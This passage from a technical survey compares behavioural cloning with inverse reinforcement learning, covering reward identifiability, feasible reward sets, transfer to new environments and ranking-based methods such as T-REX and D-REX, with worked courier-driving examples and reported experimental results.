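Cloning also maximises a likelihood, so how different are the two methods? Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this for the version of the game with an entropy bonus. Let τ be the weight on the bonus. For any reward r, the policy that maximises return plus bonus takes action a in state s with probability

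p(a | s) = exp( [Q(s, a) − V(s)] / τ )

where Q and V are the usual values but include future bonuses. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call this policy *soft-optimal*, and τ works like the temperature in low-temperature sampling.

There are two ways to choose r from the recordings. The game picks the reward under which the expert's recorded return falls least short of V(start), the best that any policy could achieve with the bonus included. Maximum likelihood picks the reward whose soft-optimal policy makes the recorded actions most probable. If the start state is fixed and every action has a certain outcome, these are the same problem, and the proof is short:

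1. By the formula for p, −τ log p(a | s) equals V(s) − Q(s, a).
2. Q(s, a) equals r(s, a) + V(s′), where s′ is the next state.
3. Each step of a run therefore contributes V(s) − V(s′) − r(s, a). When we add up the steps, every V cancels except the first, which leaves V(start) minus the run's total reward.

The left-hand side adds up to τ times the negative log-likelihood of the run, and the right-hand side is the quantity the game minimises. So the two objectives are equal, up to the factor τ, on any set of recordings.

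If outcomes are random, step 2 holds only on average, because the next state may be better or worse than expected. These differences average out to zero with unlimited data, so the two methods still agree in that limit, but they can differ on a finite sample. With random outcomes, the game is also easier to optimise, because its objective is convex in the reward and so has no false optima, while the likelihood is generally not convex.

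The equivalence also works in reverse. For any policy p in a class with bounded log-probabilities, p is the soft-optimal policy for the reward r = τ log p. Cloning is therefore a special case of this kind of inverse RL, even with limited data and random outcomes.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also improve on earlier estimates of how much data inverse RL needs. For rewards that are linear in d features, they prove that the learner's error, measured as the KL divergence over whole runs, approaches that of the best fit in its class at a rate of 1/n, where n is the number of recorded runs. Previous results for inverse RL gave 1/√n. Cutting the gap to a tenth therefore takes ten times as much data instead of a hundred times. In the simplest case, where outcomes are deterministic and the class contains the expert, the expected divergence is about d/(2n), or 0.006 for 22 features and 1,850 runs.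 They also prove that no method can estimate the weights at a faster rate in this setting.

Log-loss cloning has the same 1/n rate when the policy is a simple function of d features. The choice between cloning and inverse reinforcement learning therefore depends on whether the expert's policy or reward is easier to describe, which varies by task. A taxi driver's preferences fit into 22 weights, but a driver who follows a fixed list of turns may have a simple policy that no reward in the class explains.

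Within one environment, this kind of inverse RL is another way to fit the expert. If the reward class can explain the driver's behaviour, more data makes the robot drive more like the driver, including taking the same wrong turns. Cloning, maximum-entropy inverse RL and Abbeel and Ng's mixture all end up in the ditch in 10% of runs and earn 5.4.

This applies to the soft-optimal policy. If the robot drops the entropy bonus after fitting and maximises the recovered reward, it always stays on the main road and earns 6. This has the same effect as sampling at a low temperature, and both work here because the driver's mistakes are rarer than the correct action.

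### What practice in the environment adds

Even if both methods aim at the same policy, inverse RL can use information that cloning lacks, because the learner sees where its own actions lead. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) classifies imitation methods by what they compare. A *moment* is the average of some function of states and actions, and ε is the largest average per-step mismatch between learner and expert across these functions.

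| What the learner matches | What it needs | Example | Order of the worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards, over its own complete runs | Recordings and the environment | Inverse RL | εH |
| Action values, in the expert's states | Recordings only | Cloning | εH² |
| Action values, in the states it reaches | The environment and queries to the expert | DAgger | εμH |

In the last row, μ is again the recoverability constant.

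Suppose that in a 100-step task, a wrong first action sends the learner over a cliff for the rest of the run, and the learner makes this mistake in 10% of runs. It loses about 10 steps on average. Measured in the expert's states, the mismatch is 10% at the first step and zero at the other 99, so ε is only 0.1% and εH² is 10. Measured over the learner's own runs, the mismatch also includes every later step in the 10% of runs where the learner falls, so ε is about 10% and εH is again 10. The policy and its loss are the same, but ε is a hundred times larger under the second measure. A learner that trains until this second ε is down to 0.1% loses only about 0.1 steps.

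Getting the mismatch that low may be difficult. Swamy and colleagues also prove that when the expert can't recover from mistakes, choosing wrongly with probability κ in a single state can still cause a loss of order κH². Practice exposes such mistakes during training but doesn't reduce the loss they cause, so to keep the loss linear in the horizon, the learner has to make mistakes more rarely as the horizon grows. In a later paper, Swamy and colleagues write that inverse RL methods will not suffer from compounding errors, which is a stronger claim than this result supports.

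The table also compares worst cases. Swamy (2021), in *A unifying, game-theoretic framework for imitation learning*, concluded that a learner needs either a simulator or an expert to query to do well, and that either one is enough. The results on log-loss cloning weaken the claim that one of them is necessary, since cloning needs neither when the learner can represent the expert's policy. Practice should therefore help most when the learner can't do that, or when demonstrations are scarce. This fits the 2021 experiments, in which cloning reached the best performance on both simulated robots once it had enough data, but a reward-matching method reached it on one of them with far fewer demonstrations.

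Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, explain where the saving comes from. Their algorithm learns a model of the environment from its own runs and uses the demonstrations only to choose a reward. A reward and a model together determine a policy, so the expert has to supply only the part that practice can't. For experts that act randomly, with returns between 0 and 1, the demonstrations needed for an error of ε are of the following orders:

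- cloning: σ² log|Π| / ε²
- their algorithm: σ² log|R| / ε²

Here σ² is the variance of the expert's return, and |Π| and |R| are the numbers of candidate policies and rewards. If a policy can choose freely between two actions in each of 1,000 states, log|Π| is 693. For a million candidate rewards, log|R| is 14, so the second bound is about 50 times smaller.

However, practice doesn't change the dependence on ε. Li and colleagues prove that order σ²/ε² demonstrations are necessary in the worst case. Their guarantee also assumes that the learner's classes contain the true dynamics, the optimal policy and the true reward. Viano and colleagues show that having the true reward in the class is not enough alone in general, even if the learner can query the expert.

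### The cost of exploring

In Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, the learner must solve a complete reinforcement learning problem in every round (step 4). Ho and Ermon's method updates the policy in small steps instead, but it still needed about as much interaction with the environment as it took to train the experts from the true reward.

Suppose a route has 20 junctions with three exits each, and routes that split never rejoin. Copying the expert's choice at each recorded junction means considering 60 exits in all, while finding the best complete route for a new reward means searching among 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, routes. Swamy and colleagues (2023) prove that standard inverse RL can need a number of interactions that grows exponentially with the horizon to come within half of the expert's optimal return.

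The recordings already show which states are worth visiting, so the paper proposes starting practice runs there. One version works backwards:

1. Put the learner in states that the expert reached at the last step, and learn what to do in them.
2. Put it in states from the step before, let it try actions there, and let the policy from step 1 finish the run.
3. Continue in this way back to the first step.

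At each stage the learner has only one decision to learn, and the number of interactions grows polynomially with the horizon. But the worst-case loss is again of order εH², because the learner has practised only from the expert's states and an early mistake can take it to states outside that set.

An example from the same paper shows how this can still be better than cloning. On a road with three lanes, the top two are safe, and the expert always drives in the middle one. The learner's policy for step 2 has a fault that moves it down a lane in 10% of runs, and after that step it drives straight. A clone copies the expert at step 1, stays in the middle and loses 9.9 of 100 steps on average. A learner that practises from step 1 with its own later policies learns to move up first, because the fault then only takes it back to the middle lane. It loses nothing, so it does as well as the expert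 even though it drives differently.

Swamy and colleagues also tested a compromise, FILTER, which starts only some of the practice runs in the expert's states. With 25 demonstrations, plain cloning already matched the expert on the simulated walking robots, so they made those tasks harder by sometimes replacing the learner's action with a random one. FILTER then outperformed both cloning and standard inverse RL in four of five environments, including two mazes. Starting half the runs in the expert's states worked best for walking, while starting all runs there worked best in the mazes, where exploration is harder.

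The method requires putting the learner into any chosen state, which most simulators allow but which is much harder with a real vehicle. Starting from the expert's states also narrows the search, because the underlying procedures are only guaranteed to match policies that visit roughly the same states as the expert. They may miss a much better policy that visits other states, even if it would score higher under the inferred reward.

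## What demonstrations leave unknown about the reward

The more distinctive promise of inverse RL is that a robot can use the learned reward to plan again when the roads change. This works only if the robot has learned the right reward, or one that leads to the same choices on the new roads.

### The feasible reward set

For an expert who is assumed to be optimal, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, define the feasible reward set as

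{ r : J(expert; r) = max over π of J(π; r) }

Suppose the shortcut crosses the customer's garden and is worth −5. A careful driver who always delivers by the main road and earns 6 is then optimal. The feasible set contains every reward under which a main-road delivery is worth at least as much as either the ditch or the shortcut. It includes a reward of zero for everything, because every policy is optimal under that reward.

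The set also contains reshaped versions of the true reward. The true reward gives 6 at the bend for staying on the road. A reshaped one could give 4 at the depot for choosing the main road, then 2 at the bend for staying on it or −4 for leaving it. Each complete run has the same total under both rewards. The set puts only an upper limit on the value of routes that nobody demonstrated. The shortcut could be worth 5.9 or minus a million. If there is also an unrecorded towpath, some feasible rewards rank it above the shortcut and others below.

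The definition depends on the assumption about the expert. The original driver ends in the ditch in 10% of runs. An optimal policy can mix two actions only if they are equally good, so if the driver is assumed to be optimal, the ditch must be worth as much as a delivery, which excludes the true reward. If the driver is instead assumed to be soft-optimal, so that worse actions are less likely but still possible, a delivery must be worth τ log 9 more than the ditch, where τ is the temperature.

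Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out the whole feasible set for a soft-optimal expert whose policy p the learner knows exactly. It consists of the rewards

r(s, a) = τ log p(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

where γ is the discount factor, T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′, and v can be any function that gives each state a number. Setting v to zero gives τ log p, the reward that makes cloning a special case of inverse RL. In general, v is the value the expert would place on each state if r were the true reward. The expert's choices depend on the immediate reward plus the value of what comes next, and the learner sees only the effect of the sum.

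With 100 states and five actions, a reward consists of 500 numbers. A soft-optimal policy gives 400 independent equations for them, since the five probabilities in each state must add up to 1, and this leaves 100 degrees of freedom. An optimal policy constrains the reward even less, because it gives only inequalities. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, note that the feasible set of rewards then keeps all 500 dimensions.

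### When the ambiguity matters

If the expert is soft-optimal and the environment stays the same, the ambiguity is harmless because every reward in Cao and colleagues' formula gives the same soft-optimal policy. The ambiguity is riskier with an optimal expert, even in the same environment, because a robot that settles on the zero reward can drive into the ditch every time and still be optimal for that reward.

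Suppose there is also a ring road worth 3, and roadworks close the main road just outside the depot. A robot that still chooses the main road has to turn back and earns nothing. With the true reward, the robot takes the ring road and earns 3. With the reshaped reward, it drives into the roadworks, because that reward still gives 4 for choosing the main road. Both rewards gave every route the same total before the closure, so no recording made before then could have distinguished them.

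The error arises because the reshaped reward attaches the 4 points to an action. A reward defined only on states and actions still reflects where the actions led before the environment changed. If the robot received the points for arriving at the bend instead, it would no longer get them after the closure and would choose correctly. Cao and colleagues cite a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell, which shows that reshaping that depends on the actual next state leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment.

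### Observing the expert in different environments

One remedy is to watch experts with the same reward in different circumstances. Suppose a courier chooses between a job that pays x today and one that pays y today and z tomorrow. A soft-optimal courier with temperature 1 and discount factor γ chooses the second job with log-odds of y − x + γz. If a patient courier with γ = 0.9 favours the second job at odds of 7.4 to 1, the log-odds are 2, which is consistent with many combinations of y − x and z. If an impatient courier with γ = 0.5 and the same reward favours the first job at the same odds, the log-odds are −2. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives z = 10, and then y − x = −7.

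Cao and colleagues prove more generally that two soft-optimal experts who share a reward but have different discount factors or dynamics determine that reward up to a constant, provided the two problems differ enough. The problems don't differ enough if some reshaping of the reward would leave both experts' behaviour unchanged. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this as being able to reshape the reward in each environment separately and get the same new reward. In *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Rolland, Viano and colleagues reduced the requirement to a condition on the rank of a matrix built from the two sets of dynamics.

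Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that a learner can identify a reward that depends only on the state if it observes the expert in several suitably chosen environments. In their setting, the learner still can't determine the constant added to every reward, or the reward's scale, because doubling every reward doesn't change what an optimal expert does. Cao and colleagues show that one environment can be enough if the task has a deadline and the expert's behaviour changes as it approaches while the reward stays the same. The learner must also know the final reward, and the expert must be able to reach every state and affect how long it spends in each.

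These theorems assume that the learner knows the experts' policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that a learner with only an approximation may be unable to rule out a reward opposite to the true one. In their example, there are two states, and the expert prefers one of them. In the first environment, the expert's actions have no effect on the next state, so it acts at random. In the second, they have a very small effect. The rank condition holds, but the true reward with its sign reversed fits the first expert perfectly and the second almost perfectly. In a new environment where actions have a large effect, a policy that optimises the reversed reward performs poorly.

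Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how different the environments are by an angle θ. This angle is close to zero when some reshaping, other than adding a constant, is invisible in one environment and nearly invisible in the other. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal for the learned reward, they prove that the loss from using that reward under any other dynamics is at most

ε̂ / (η σ sin²(θ/2))

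where η and σ are constants of the problem. Reducing θ from 60 to 6 degrees makes the bound about 91 times larger. The constants can be much worse. In the usual entropy-regularised setting, the bound includes a factor exp(2RH/τ), where R is the largest reward and H the effective horizon. With R = 1, H = 10 and τ = 1, that factor is about 485 million, and it grows as τ falls. A more decisive expert thus makes the guarantee weaker, because the learner sees less of how the expert ranks the alternatives. These are worst-case bounds, and in the researchers' grid-world tests, where experts moved in winds from different directions, rewards transferred better when stronger winds made the environments more different.

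With only one expert, they prove a guarantee for environments close to the original. Part of its error shrinks as the learned reward fits the expert better. The rest depends on how much the dynamics have changed, and more demonstrations don't reduce it.

### Does a learned reward transfer better than a copied policy?

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the environment for each new demonstration. Their method first tries every available environment, then picks the one where the expert's behaviour should reveal the most about what is still uncertain. For environments outside the available set, they prove a bound with two terms. One falls roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other comes from aspects of the reward that affect behaviour in the new environment but in none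 of the available ones, so more data from the available ones cannot reduce it.

They then compared methods on random problems with 20 states and five actions, giving each method 100 demonstrations. The table shows each method's worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments, multiplied by 100. In the "uniform" training sets, rewards transferred about equally poorly between any two environments. In the "mixed" sets, some pairs of environments were much more alike than others.

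| Method | Demonstrations from | Uniform set | Mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Inverse RL | one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Generative adversarial imitation | one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| Robust imitation (one policy for all) | several | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Inverse RL, environments in turn | several | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Inverse RL, environments chosen by the learner | several | 2.86 | 12.63 |

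With demonstrations from a single environment, inverse RL did worse than cloning on both sets, even though it could optimise a new policy for every test environment while the clone used the same one throughout. On the uniform sets, most of the improvement came from varied demonstrations, since a single robust policy also reduced the loss to about a third of the clone's. On the mixed sets, inverse RL clearly outperformed cloning only when the learner chose well where to watch the expert. (The last row is for a version that skips the initial round. The full method scored 2.93 and 13.63.)

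When the learner selected the most informative environments from 100 random mazes, it often chose mazes with no way to reach a goal. A soft-optimal expert wanders evenly around such a maze, so the learner can infer that all the squares within reach are worth the same. Choosing mazes this way, the learner needed 20 demonstrations to match what it achieved with 100 when it took the mazes in turn.

This test favoured inverse RL in other respects. The experts really were soft-optimal, and the learner knew their temperature and could compute optimal policies exactly.

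### When there are only recordings

A robot with recordings but no map also doesn't know where the untried actions lead. Lazzati and colleagues study a learner with recordings of an expert and of a second policy that may explore more. They prove that unless the recordings cover enough of the environment, even unlimited data don't determine the feasible set. The learner can instead estimate two sets. The smaller set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal in every environment consistent with the recordings, and the larger set contains those that make the expert optimal in at least one such environment.

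Suppose a candidate reward gives 6 for the driver's usual delivery and 10 for arriving at the market. The driver isn't optimal for this reward if the shortcut leads to the market, but may be if it leads nowhere. Because no recording shows where the shortcut leads, the reward belongs to the larger set but not the smaller one.

Lazzati and colleagues give a simple reward that is always safe in this sense, which assigns 0 to the expert's actions and −1 to any other. But a robot that optimises it just copies the expert. More generally, no policy scores higher than the expert under a feasible reward in the expert's own environment. If a learner optimises such a reward there and still outperforms the expert under the true one, it was lucky in its choice among policies that score equally under the learned reward.

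*Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (Zhao et al., 2023) uses pessimism to infer rewards from recordings. According to Lazzati and colleagues, these rewards are safe to optimise only if the recordings cover every state and action that any policy could reach. With partial coverage, the method still produces rewards that make the expert nearly optimal, but only if the policy behind the recordings is close enough to the expert's. Offline RL with recorded rewards needs less coverage, since data covering one good policy is enough. Inferring a reward needs more because an expert is optimal only in comparison with all the alternatives, so the learner has to know what those would have led to.

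The feasible set is harder to estimate in large problems, even with good access to the expert. In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024), Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli prove that the number of samples of the expert's actions needed to estimate it grows at least in proportion to the number of states, even if rewards and dynamics are linear in known features. They instead propose testing each candidate reward by how far the expert falls short of the best possible return under that reward. They also point out that if the features are poorly chosen, the zero reward can be the only feasible one.

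### Optimising a wrong reward

If r̂ is the learned reward and r the true one, then for any policy

J(π; r̂) = J(π; r) + Σ d(π) × (r̂ − r)

The last term is the total error along the policy's path. Optimising r̂ favours policies with a high true return, but also policies that accumulate a lot of positive error. Errors are likely to be small where the expert's behaviour constrains the reward, so the largest errors tend to be in states without data.

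Suppose the main road is closed and the robot has ten other routes, none of them recorded. One is worth 4 and the others nothing. If each worthless route independently has a 10% chance of a learned value above 4, and the good route's value is learned correctly, the robot picks a worthless route 61% of the time. With 49 worthless routes, it does so more than 99% of the time, so searching more routes makes the outcome worse. All these learned rewards fit the recordings as long as they give no route a value above 6.

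Inverse RL is partly protected against this during training, because it lowers the reward for anything the learner does more often than the expert. That correction stops once the reward is fixed, as it is when the robot uses that reward in a new environment.

Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that a reward can fit the demonstrations and still misrepresent the task's goal. They propose keeping a set of candidate rewards, including some for which the expert is good but not optimal. The learner then looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case *regret*, the most it could fall short of the best policy under any candidate reward.

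For the courier's robot, suppose the shortcut is worth 10 under one candidate reward and −5 under the other. If the robot takes it with probability q and otherwise stays on the main road, its regret is 4(1 − q) in the first case and 11q in the second. The worst-case regret is smallest at q = 4/15, so the robot takes the shortcut in about 27% of runs. It then earns about 7.1 on average if the shortcut is good and 3.1 if it crosses the garden. The driver earns 5.4, so the method limits regret but doesn't guarantee that the robot does as well as the driver.

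The choice of candidates matters more than the formula. The driver falls 4.6 short of optimal if the shortcut is worth 10, but only 0.6 short if it is worth −5. With a tolerance of 1, only the second candidate, the garden, remains and the robot stays on the road, while with a tolerance of 5, both remain. Zhou and Li suggest adjusting the tolerance according to how well the resulting policy works, which requires someone who can judge the policy. In their experiments, the method outperformed standard imitation methods on difficult tasks with few demonstrations and in new environments.

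### Averaging the feasible set

Lazzati and Metelli look for a compromise between picking any feasible reward, which they consider too optimistic, and preparing for the worst one, which can be too cautious. They choose the policy with the smallest average loss over the feasible set. Because return is linear in the reward, this policy is optimal for the average reward, which they call the *centroid*.

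The feasible set is unbounded, so it has no average until someone restricts it. A common choice limits each reward to between −1 and 1, but Lazzati and Metelli show that this makes some expert policies more likely than others before the learner has seen any data. They instead limit the values that the reward produces, in a way that treats all the policies an expert might demonstrate equally. After rescaling, the estimated centroid for an optimal expert who always acts the same way in the same state is

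- 1 for the expert's action in a visited state
- 0 for any other action in a visited state
- 1/A for every action in an unvisited state, where A is the number of actions

If the expert is soft-optimal and every state is reachable, the centroid is log p(a | s), which again corresponds to cloning.

The learner can estimate the centroid from recordings alone. If the expert visits 100 states and each appears in at least 1% of runs, about 920 runs are enough to recover the optimal expert's centroid exactly with 99% confidence, provided the runs are long enough. The centroid also keeps the learner from pursuing large imagined rewards in unvisited states. With five actions, it assigns a reward of 0.2 to each step in an unvisited state, compared with 1 for repeating the expert's action in a visited one.

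But maximising this reward means repeating the expert's actions as often as possible. Lazzati and Metelli tested it in a grid where the expert moved right for a few steps and then stopped. In the new environment, each movement action moved the agent in the opposite direction. The learned policy tried to replay the expert's actions in the states the expert had visited. That is sensible if the expert cared about the actions themselves, but not if the expert wanted to reach a square on the right.

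Treating all policies equally is neutral, but it leaves out most of what makes a reward useful for generalising. A person who saw the demonstration would probably guess that the goal was a place, because people's goals often are. The averaging method does not favour such goals, and Lazzati and Metelli note that its equal treatment of policies may not carry over to the new environment. They also cite earlier work that tried the soft-optimal version of this reward and found that it could cause errors in new environments, so those researchers added assumptions about the reward.

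### Mistakes or goals?

Every result so far assumes a particular link between the expert's reward and behaviour. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They split behaviour into a reward and a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner includes the expert's biases and limitations. The learner sees only the policy and has to infer both the reward and the planner.

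They prove that any reward is compatible with any policy, given a suitable planner. The driver might want to deliver parcels and sometimes steer badly, or might want to end up in the ditch and be very bad at getting there. Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve this, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as an explanation can be:

- a perfect planner whose reward is simply to do whatever the driver does
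- a planner that ignores its reward and follows the driver's policy, with a reward of zero
- a planner that always makes the worst choice, with the sign of the reward reversed

Each of these explanations needs little more than a description of the driver's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the correct explanation is probably more complex, because it contains information about the driver's goals and failings that the behaviour doesn't determine. Choosing the simplest explanation could therefore lead to the wrong answer.

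More environments don't help either, because a planner that always makes the worst choice under the reversed reward behaves exactly like a perfect planner under the original reward in every environment. This doesn't contradict the identifiability theorems, which fix the planner in advance. At the bend, for example, the driver stays on the road nine times out of ten. If the learner assumes a soft-optimal driver with τ = 2.73, it correctly infers that a delivery is worth 6 more than the ditch. If it assumes τ = 1, it infers a difference of 2.2, and if it assumes that the driver prefers worse outcomes, it infers a negative difference.

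The result is less discouraging than it may sound, because we can make assumptions about people when inferring their goals. One such assumption, soft-optimality, is that mistakes are rarer the more reward they lose. It works reasonably well for a driver who occasionally takes a wrong turn but badly for one who makes the same mistake every day. Villin and colleagues, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, also extend their guarantees to experts who don't fit the assumed model exactly, with an extra error that depends on how suboptimal the expert is.

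Researchers can also model particular errors. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models people who have false beliefs or whose preferences change as a temptation gets closer. In the courier example, the driver may not know about the shortcut. Suppose the robot starts out 90% confident that the shortcut is worth 10 rather than −5, and assumes that a driver who knew about a good shortcut would take it. If there is an 80% chance that the driver knows about it, seeing no run that uses it lowers the robot's confidence to 64%. If that chance is only 10%, confidence stays at 89%. The shortcut is worthwhile only if the robot is at least 73% confident, so with the same recordings it stays on the main road in the first case and takes the shortcut in the second.

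In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues instead tried to learn the expert's biases from data by training a neural network to imitate the expert's planning. They still had to assume either that the expert was close to optimal or that the true reward was known for some tasks. Learning the planner gave better rewards than assuming the wrong bias, but this gain was smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network. Someone can also rule out the reversed reward more directly by telling the learner that ditches are bad or by ranking a few of the runs.

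## Extra knowledge that lets the learner exceed the expert

Telling a learner that ditches are bad gives it little information, but it changes the guarantees we can make about its performance. Abbeel and Ng's method aims only to match the expert because it allows for reward weights that make a ditch valuable. Ruling out those weights lets the learner depart from the expert in ways that can only help.

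### Knowing which features are good

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, built an algorithm on this idea in 2007. They also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, but their weights are never negative and add up to 1. A harmful feature enters with its sign reversed, so a run that ends in the ditch counts as −1. The learner then plays a game against an opponent who chooses the weights w:

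v* = max over π, min over w of w · (μ(π) − μ(expert))

The learner looks for the policy with the largest lead over the expert under the least favourable weights. That lead, v*, can't be negative, because the learner could match the expert's feature expectations and so tie under any weights. It is positive if some policy does better than the expert on every feature, since that policy gets more reward whatever the weights are.

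Suppose the courier's robot is told that deliveries by either route are good and that the ditch is bad. If it always stays on the main road, it leads the driver by 0.1 on main-road deliveries and by 0.1 on the ditch, but ties on shortcut deliveries. The opponent then puts all the weight on shortcut deliveries, so the lead is zero. If the robot takes the shortcut in 5% of runs, it leads by 0.05 on both kinds of delivery and by 0.1 on the ditch, so v* is 0.05. With the true values of 6 and 10, this robot earns 6.2, compared with the driver's 5.4. It limits its use of the shortcut because, given only what it was told, a shortcut delivery could be worth almost nothing.

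The guarantee depends on the signs being right. If the shortcut is worth −5, the same robot earns 5.45, still slightly more than the driver, but only because it also avoids the ditch.

When the sign of a feature is uncertain, Syed and Schapire recommend entering the feature twice, once with each sign. The opponent can then put all the weight on whichever version the learner does worse on, so even one such feature reduces the guaranteed gain, v*, to zero. With the shortcut entered twice, a robot that stays out of the ditch and one that copies the driver both have a worst-case lead of zero, even though the first is clearly better. If every feature is entered with both signs, the learner is back to matching the expert.

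The algorithm finds a good policy for this game as follows:

1. Give all k features equal weight.
2. Find the best policy for the current weights.
3. Compare its feature expectations with the expert's, and shift weight towards the features on which it compares worst.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then return a mixture that uses each of the policies equally often.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the result satisfies

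J(learner) ≥ J(expert) + v* − ε

The numbers of rounds and recorded runs needed grow only with the logarithm of k, the number of features. With 1,000 features, an error of 10% of the largest possible return and 95% confidence, about 19,000 runs are enough if the other calculations are exact. Abbeel and Ng's formula gives about 2.1 million, although Syed and Schapire believe their sharper analysis would also apply to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

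A test of the method used a simulator with a three-lane highway. The features given to the learner encoded that speed is good and that collisions and leaving the road are bad. One expert drove at top speed and was indifferent to collisions, while the other drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
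| Fast expert | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Learner with the fast expert's data | fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Learner with the bad expert's data | medium | 0 | 0 |
| Learner with no expert | medium | 0 | 0 |

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm reproduced each expert's figures exactly. With the bad expert, Syed and Schapire's learner got the same results as a learner that had no demonstrations and maximised its worst-case return. The whole improvement therefore came from the prior knowledge in the features.

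The fast expert did contribute something, because the learner kept to top speed. But v* is zero here, since nobody can drive faster than the fast expert and the opponent can put all the weight on speed. The theorem therefore guaranteed only that the learner would do about as well as the expert, and the drop in collisions went beyond that.

Knowing the signs may be hard because many features, such as the distance to the car in front, are good only up to a point. Somebody has to split these features into parts that are always good or always bad.

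Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, extend this kind of result to tasks described by a causal diagram, a graph of which variables directly affect which others. The diagram can include variables the learner doesn't observe, such as a warning light that the driver sees but the learner's camera misses. They give a graphical condition for when cloning can match the expert's performance. They then use parametric knowledge about the unknown reward to obtain a policy that can consistently dominate the expert. Here too, the improvement comes from prior knowledge of the reward.

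### Ranking the demonstrations

People who can't list the relevant features may still be able to say which of two runs went better. Each comparison rules out the zero reward and any reward that would rank the two runs in the opposite order.

Comparisons can provide information that a perfect demonstration lacks. If an expert always takes the main road, the robot can infer that it is the best route, but not whether the ring road is better than the ditch. A ranking of all three would let the robot choose the ring road when roadworks close the main road.

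Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, turned rankings into a method called T-REX. It works from recorded states and doesn't need to know the expert's actions:

1. Somebody ranks the recorded runs from worst to best.
2. The program cuts short snippets from pairs of runs and labels each pair of snippets according to which run ranked higher.
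3. A neural network learns to assign a reward to each state so that snippets from better runs tend to have higher totals.
4. The learner uses reinforcement learning to find a policy that maximises this reward, with no further human input.

In step 3, if R_i and R_j are the predicted totals for two snippets, the network's probability that snippet j comes from the better run is

exp(R_j) / (exp(R_i) + exp(R_j))

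A lead of 2 corresponds to a probability of 88%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the given labels as likely as possible.

The learner can outperform all the recorded runs if the learned reward keeps rising beyond them. Suppose the runs show a simulated robot covering 10, 20 and 30 metres, ranked from worst to best. A network that learns to reward forward movement will give a higher total to a run of 100 metres. This extrapolation is also the main risk, because a ranking doesn't show where a trend ends. If a person ranks laps at 20, 30 and 40 km/h from worst to best, the network may learn that faster is always better, even on a bend that nobody can take at 100 km/h.

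Rankings also provide little information about options that don't appear in any of the runs. The robot can learn to avoid the ditch from a ranking of the courier's main-road runs, as it can from recorded rewards, but it can't learn whether to take the shortcut.

### Making a ranking out of noise

In a later paper from the same year, Brown and colleagues replaced the human ranking with the assumption that a clone of the expert performs worse as more noise is added to its actions. Their method, D-REX, clones the expert and runs the clone with different probabilities of taking a random action at each step. It ranks runs with less noise above runs with more, trains a reward on this ranking as in T-REX, and optimises a policy for that reward.

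The idea is that things that become more common as noise increases are probably bad, things that become rarer are probably good, and things that stay equally common probably don't matter.

The researchers tested both methods on Atari games. They hid the score from the learner and used demonstrations from reinforcement learning agents whose training had stopped early. The D-REX paper also includes a simple baseline, an agent that gets a reward of 1 for every time step it survives. The table compares average scores with the score of the best single demonstration, which differed between the two methods.

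| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX | Reward of 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 | 1 |
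| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

T-REX outperformed the best demonstration in seven of eight games. D-REX did so in six of seven games and on both simulated robots in its tests.

These are real improvements over the demonstrations, but several details make them less impressive. The demonstrations were deliberately weak. For each task, the researchers trained three policies and reported the one with the highest true score, which a learner without access to that score couldn't do. On the one-legged Hopper robot, generative adversarial imitation, which uses no ranking, also beat the best demonstration. It averaged 2,700, while D-REX averaged 2,072 and the best demonstration scored 1,168.

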